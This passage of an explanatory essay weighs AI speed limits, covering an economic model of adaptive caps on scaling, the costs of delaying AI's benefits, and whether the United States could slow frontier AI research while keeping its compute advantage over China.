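Gradual changes also reduce the risk of a sudden jump in AI capabilities when a limit ends. Suppose a government restricts the computing power used for training, but companies keep buying chips and improving their methods. Once the restriction ends, they might quickly train much stronger models. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* points out that this happens only if the government suddenly reverses the policy or companies evade it, and if progress can largely catch up with where it would have been. An institution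 that used the delay to prepare for one new generation of models could then face several at once.

### What economic theory says about speed limits

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, analyse a speed limit that changes with the evidence. In their model, a firm scales up a technology that may prove beneficial or harmful, and cannot scale it back. People learn about the technology by scaling it up, which risks irreversible harm, and by waiting, which delays the benefits. The firm may know more than the regulator, and it may care less than society about the harm or receive more than its share of the gains.

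An adaptive speed limit is a cap on how far the firm can scale up the technology in each period. The firm pays no tax below the cap and cannot go above it. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, and revises it as new information arrives.

Their first theorem is that no other policy gives society a better worst-case result when the regulator does not know how the firm learns or exactly what it wants. This is partly because the regulator does not need to push a cautious firm to go faster. Suppose a technology would bring society a gain of 10 if it is good and a loss of 20 if it is bad, while the firm would gain 10 or lose only 2. Society should go ahead only if the chance that the technology is good exceeds two in three, but the firm will go ahead if it exceeds one in six. So if the firm privately learns something bad enough to make it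 hold back, society should want it to hold back too.

The second theorem states that, if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent policy with these worst-case guarantees. A policy is time-consistent if the regulator never reaches a point where another policy for the remaining time would do at least as well in every case and better in some. If a policy lacks this property, a firm may expect the regulator to change policy and may act to encourage the change.

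Koh and Sanguanmoo then extend the model so that a harmful technology can become safe while society waits, for example because legislators pass better rules or researchers develop safeguards. They assume that making a technology safe takes at least as long when it is more widespread. Suppose institutions have a 20% chance each year of making a technology safe at its current scale, but only a 10% chance at a larger one. Their chance of succeeding within five years is then 67% at the current scale and 41% at the larger one. The two theorems still hold, with a cap that accounts for this extra benefit of waiting.

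The extension suggests that an institution's slowness is not always a good reason to wait. A year's delay is worth more if the institution has a 20% chance of fixing the problem in that year than if it has a 2% chance. Speeding up an institution can therefore make a short delay more worthwhile, even though it makes a long delay less necessary.

The model does not determine which institution should set the cap. It has one regulator, which knows society's interests, and no foreign competitor. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave it to democratic debate to settle how high the cap should be, who should set it and how to enforce it. In a June 2026 version of the paper, before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, they wrote that the 2023 call for a pause seemed premature in hindsight and that AI might still be some distance from needing any such policy.

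### What waiting costs

Delay postpones AI's benefits as well as its dangers. In September, Amodei wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and mentioned that his father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI would eventually prevent a million deaths a year, and a delay pushed all of this back, each month of delay would mean about 83,000 more deaths.

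Slowing AI development would sacrifice less if something else is already delaying the benefits, as the FDA's queue might for new drugs. It also leaves existing models in use, so hospitals and researchers could keep finding better ways to use them. Restricting a use, by contrast, gives up its benefits immediately.

A country that slows down also risks being overtaken by a rival. Amodei gives this as a reason not to stop AI development altogether, because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026), puts the American lead over China at six to nine months, while Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap between the best models at two to three months. A one-year delay would exceed either lead if China kept going at the same speed.

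China might not keep going at the same speed, though. Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have less capable models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal.

### Can the United States afford to slow down?

Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that it can. The essay, from the research organisation Forethought, takes the safety case for pacing as given and considers the effect on national security. Parrack thinks America's real advantage over China is having about nine times as much computing power, which should last for years, rather than a research lead of a few months. Wang estimates that the US has about seven times as much.

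Research does not speed up in proportion to computing power, because people can't run every experiment at the same time. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab with 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese one might do research about 1.9 times as fast. The American lab could therefore slow down somewhat and still keep up with the Chinese one.

The size of the cap matters. Under Larsen and Dean's 15% limit, that American lab could use the equivalent of 52.5% of the Chinese lab's total computing power on capabilities. That is enough to match a Chinese lab that uses half its computing power on capabilities, but not one that uses 64%.

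Slowing research would also leave more computing power for running AI in the economy and the armed forces. Suppose China has one unit of computing power and the United States has nine, and each spends half a unit on research. China has half a unit left and the United States has 8.5, or 17 times as much.

Parrack also thinks a slower pace might delay progress less than it seems. OpenAI has already lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, some of which more careful work might have avoided. Slowing down would also give American companies time to improve their security. If they don't, China could steal much of the lead overnight.

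Parrack considers three objections. China might pool its computing power when American companies cannot, export controls on chips might fail, or the United States might accidentally lose its lead.

The first objection is serious because individual labs, not countries, train AI models. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that what matters is whether China can concentrate enough computing power in one lab. If five American companies shared the nine units equally, each would have 1.8 units, while a pooled Chinese project would have one. A 15% cap would leave each American company with 0.27 units for capabilities, about half of the 0.5 units the Chinese project would have if it used half its computing power for them. The United States could respond by letting its companies pool computing power too, or by loosening the cap.

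The second objection depends on decisions the US government has not made. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes the US as choosing between a deal with China and stricter enforcement of its export controls, and considers a middle path more likely. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, thinks controls can delay China but cannot secure a lasting lead. A pacing policy that relies on the gap in computing power would therefore need regular review, and might have to loosen if the gap narrowed.

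The American advantage could also make an agreement harder to reach. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be prepared to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal. Yet Parrack's case for slowing down safely depends on the United States staying ahead. That case might support a delay of about a year, but Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years and therefore probably require China's cooperation.

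Fear of China also changes which forms of relief seem to have the smallest downsides. A tax on automation would reduce the widespread use of AI that Parrack counts as a large part of the American advantage. A cap on research would slow research rather than use. Hiring more testers and securing the labs would slow neither by much, so a government could do both now, whatever it thinks about China.
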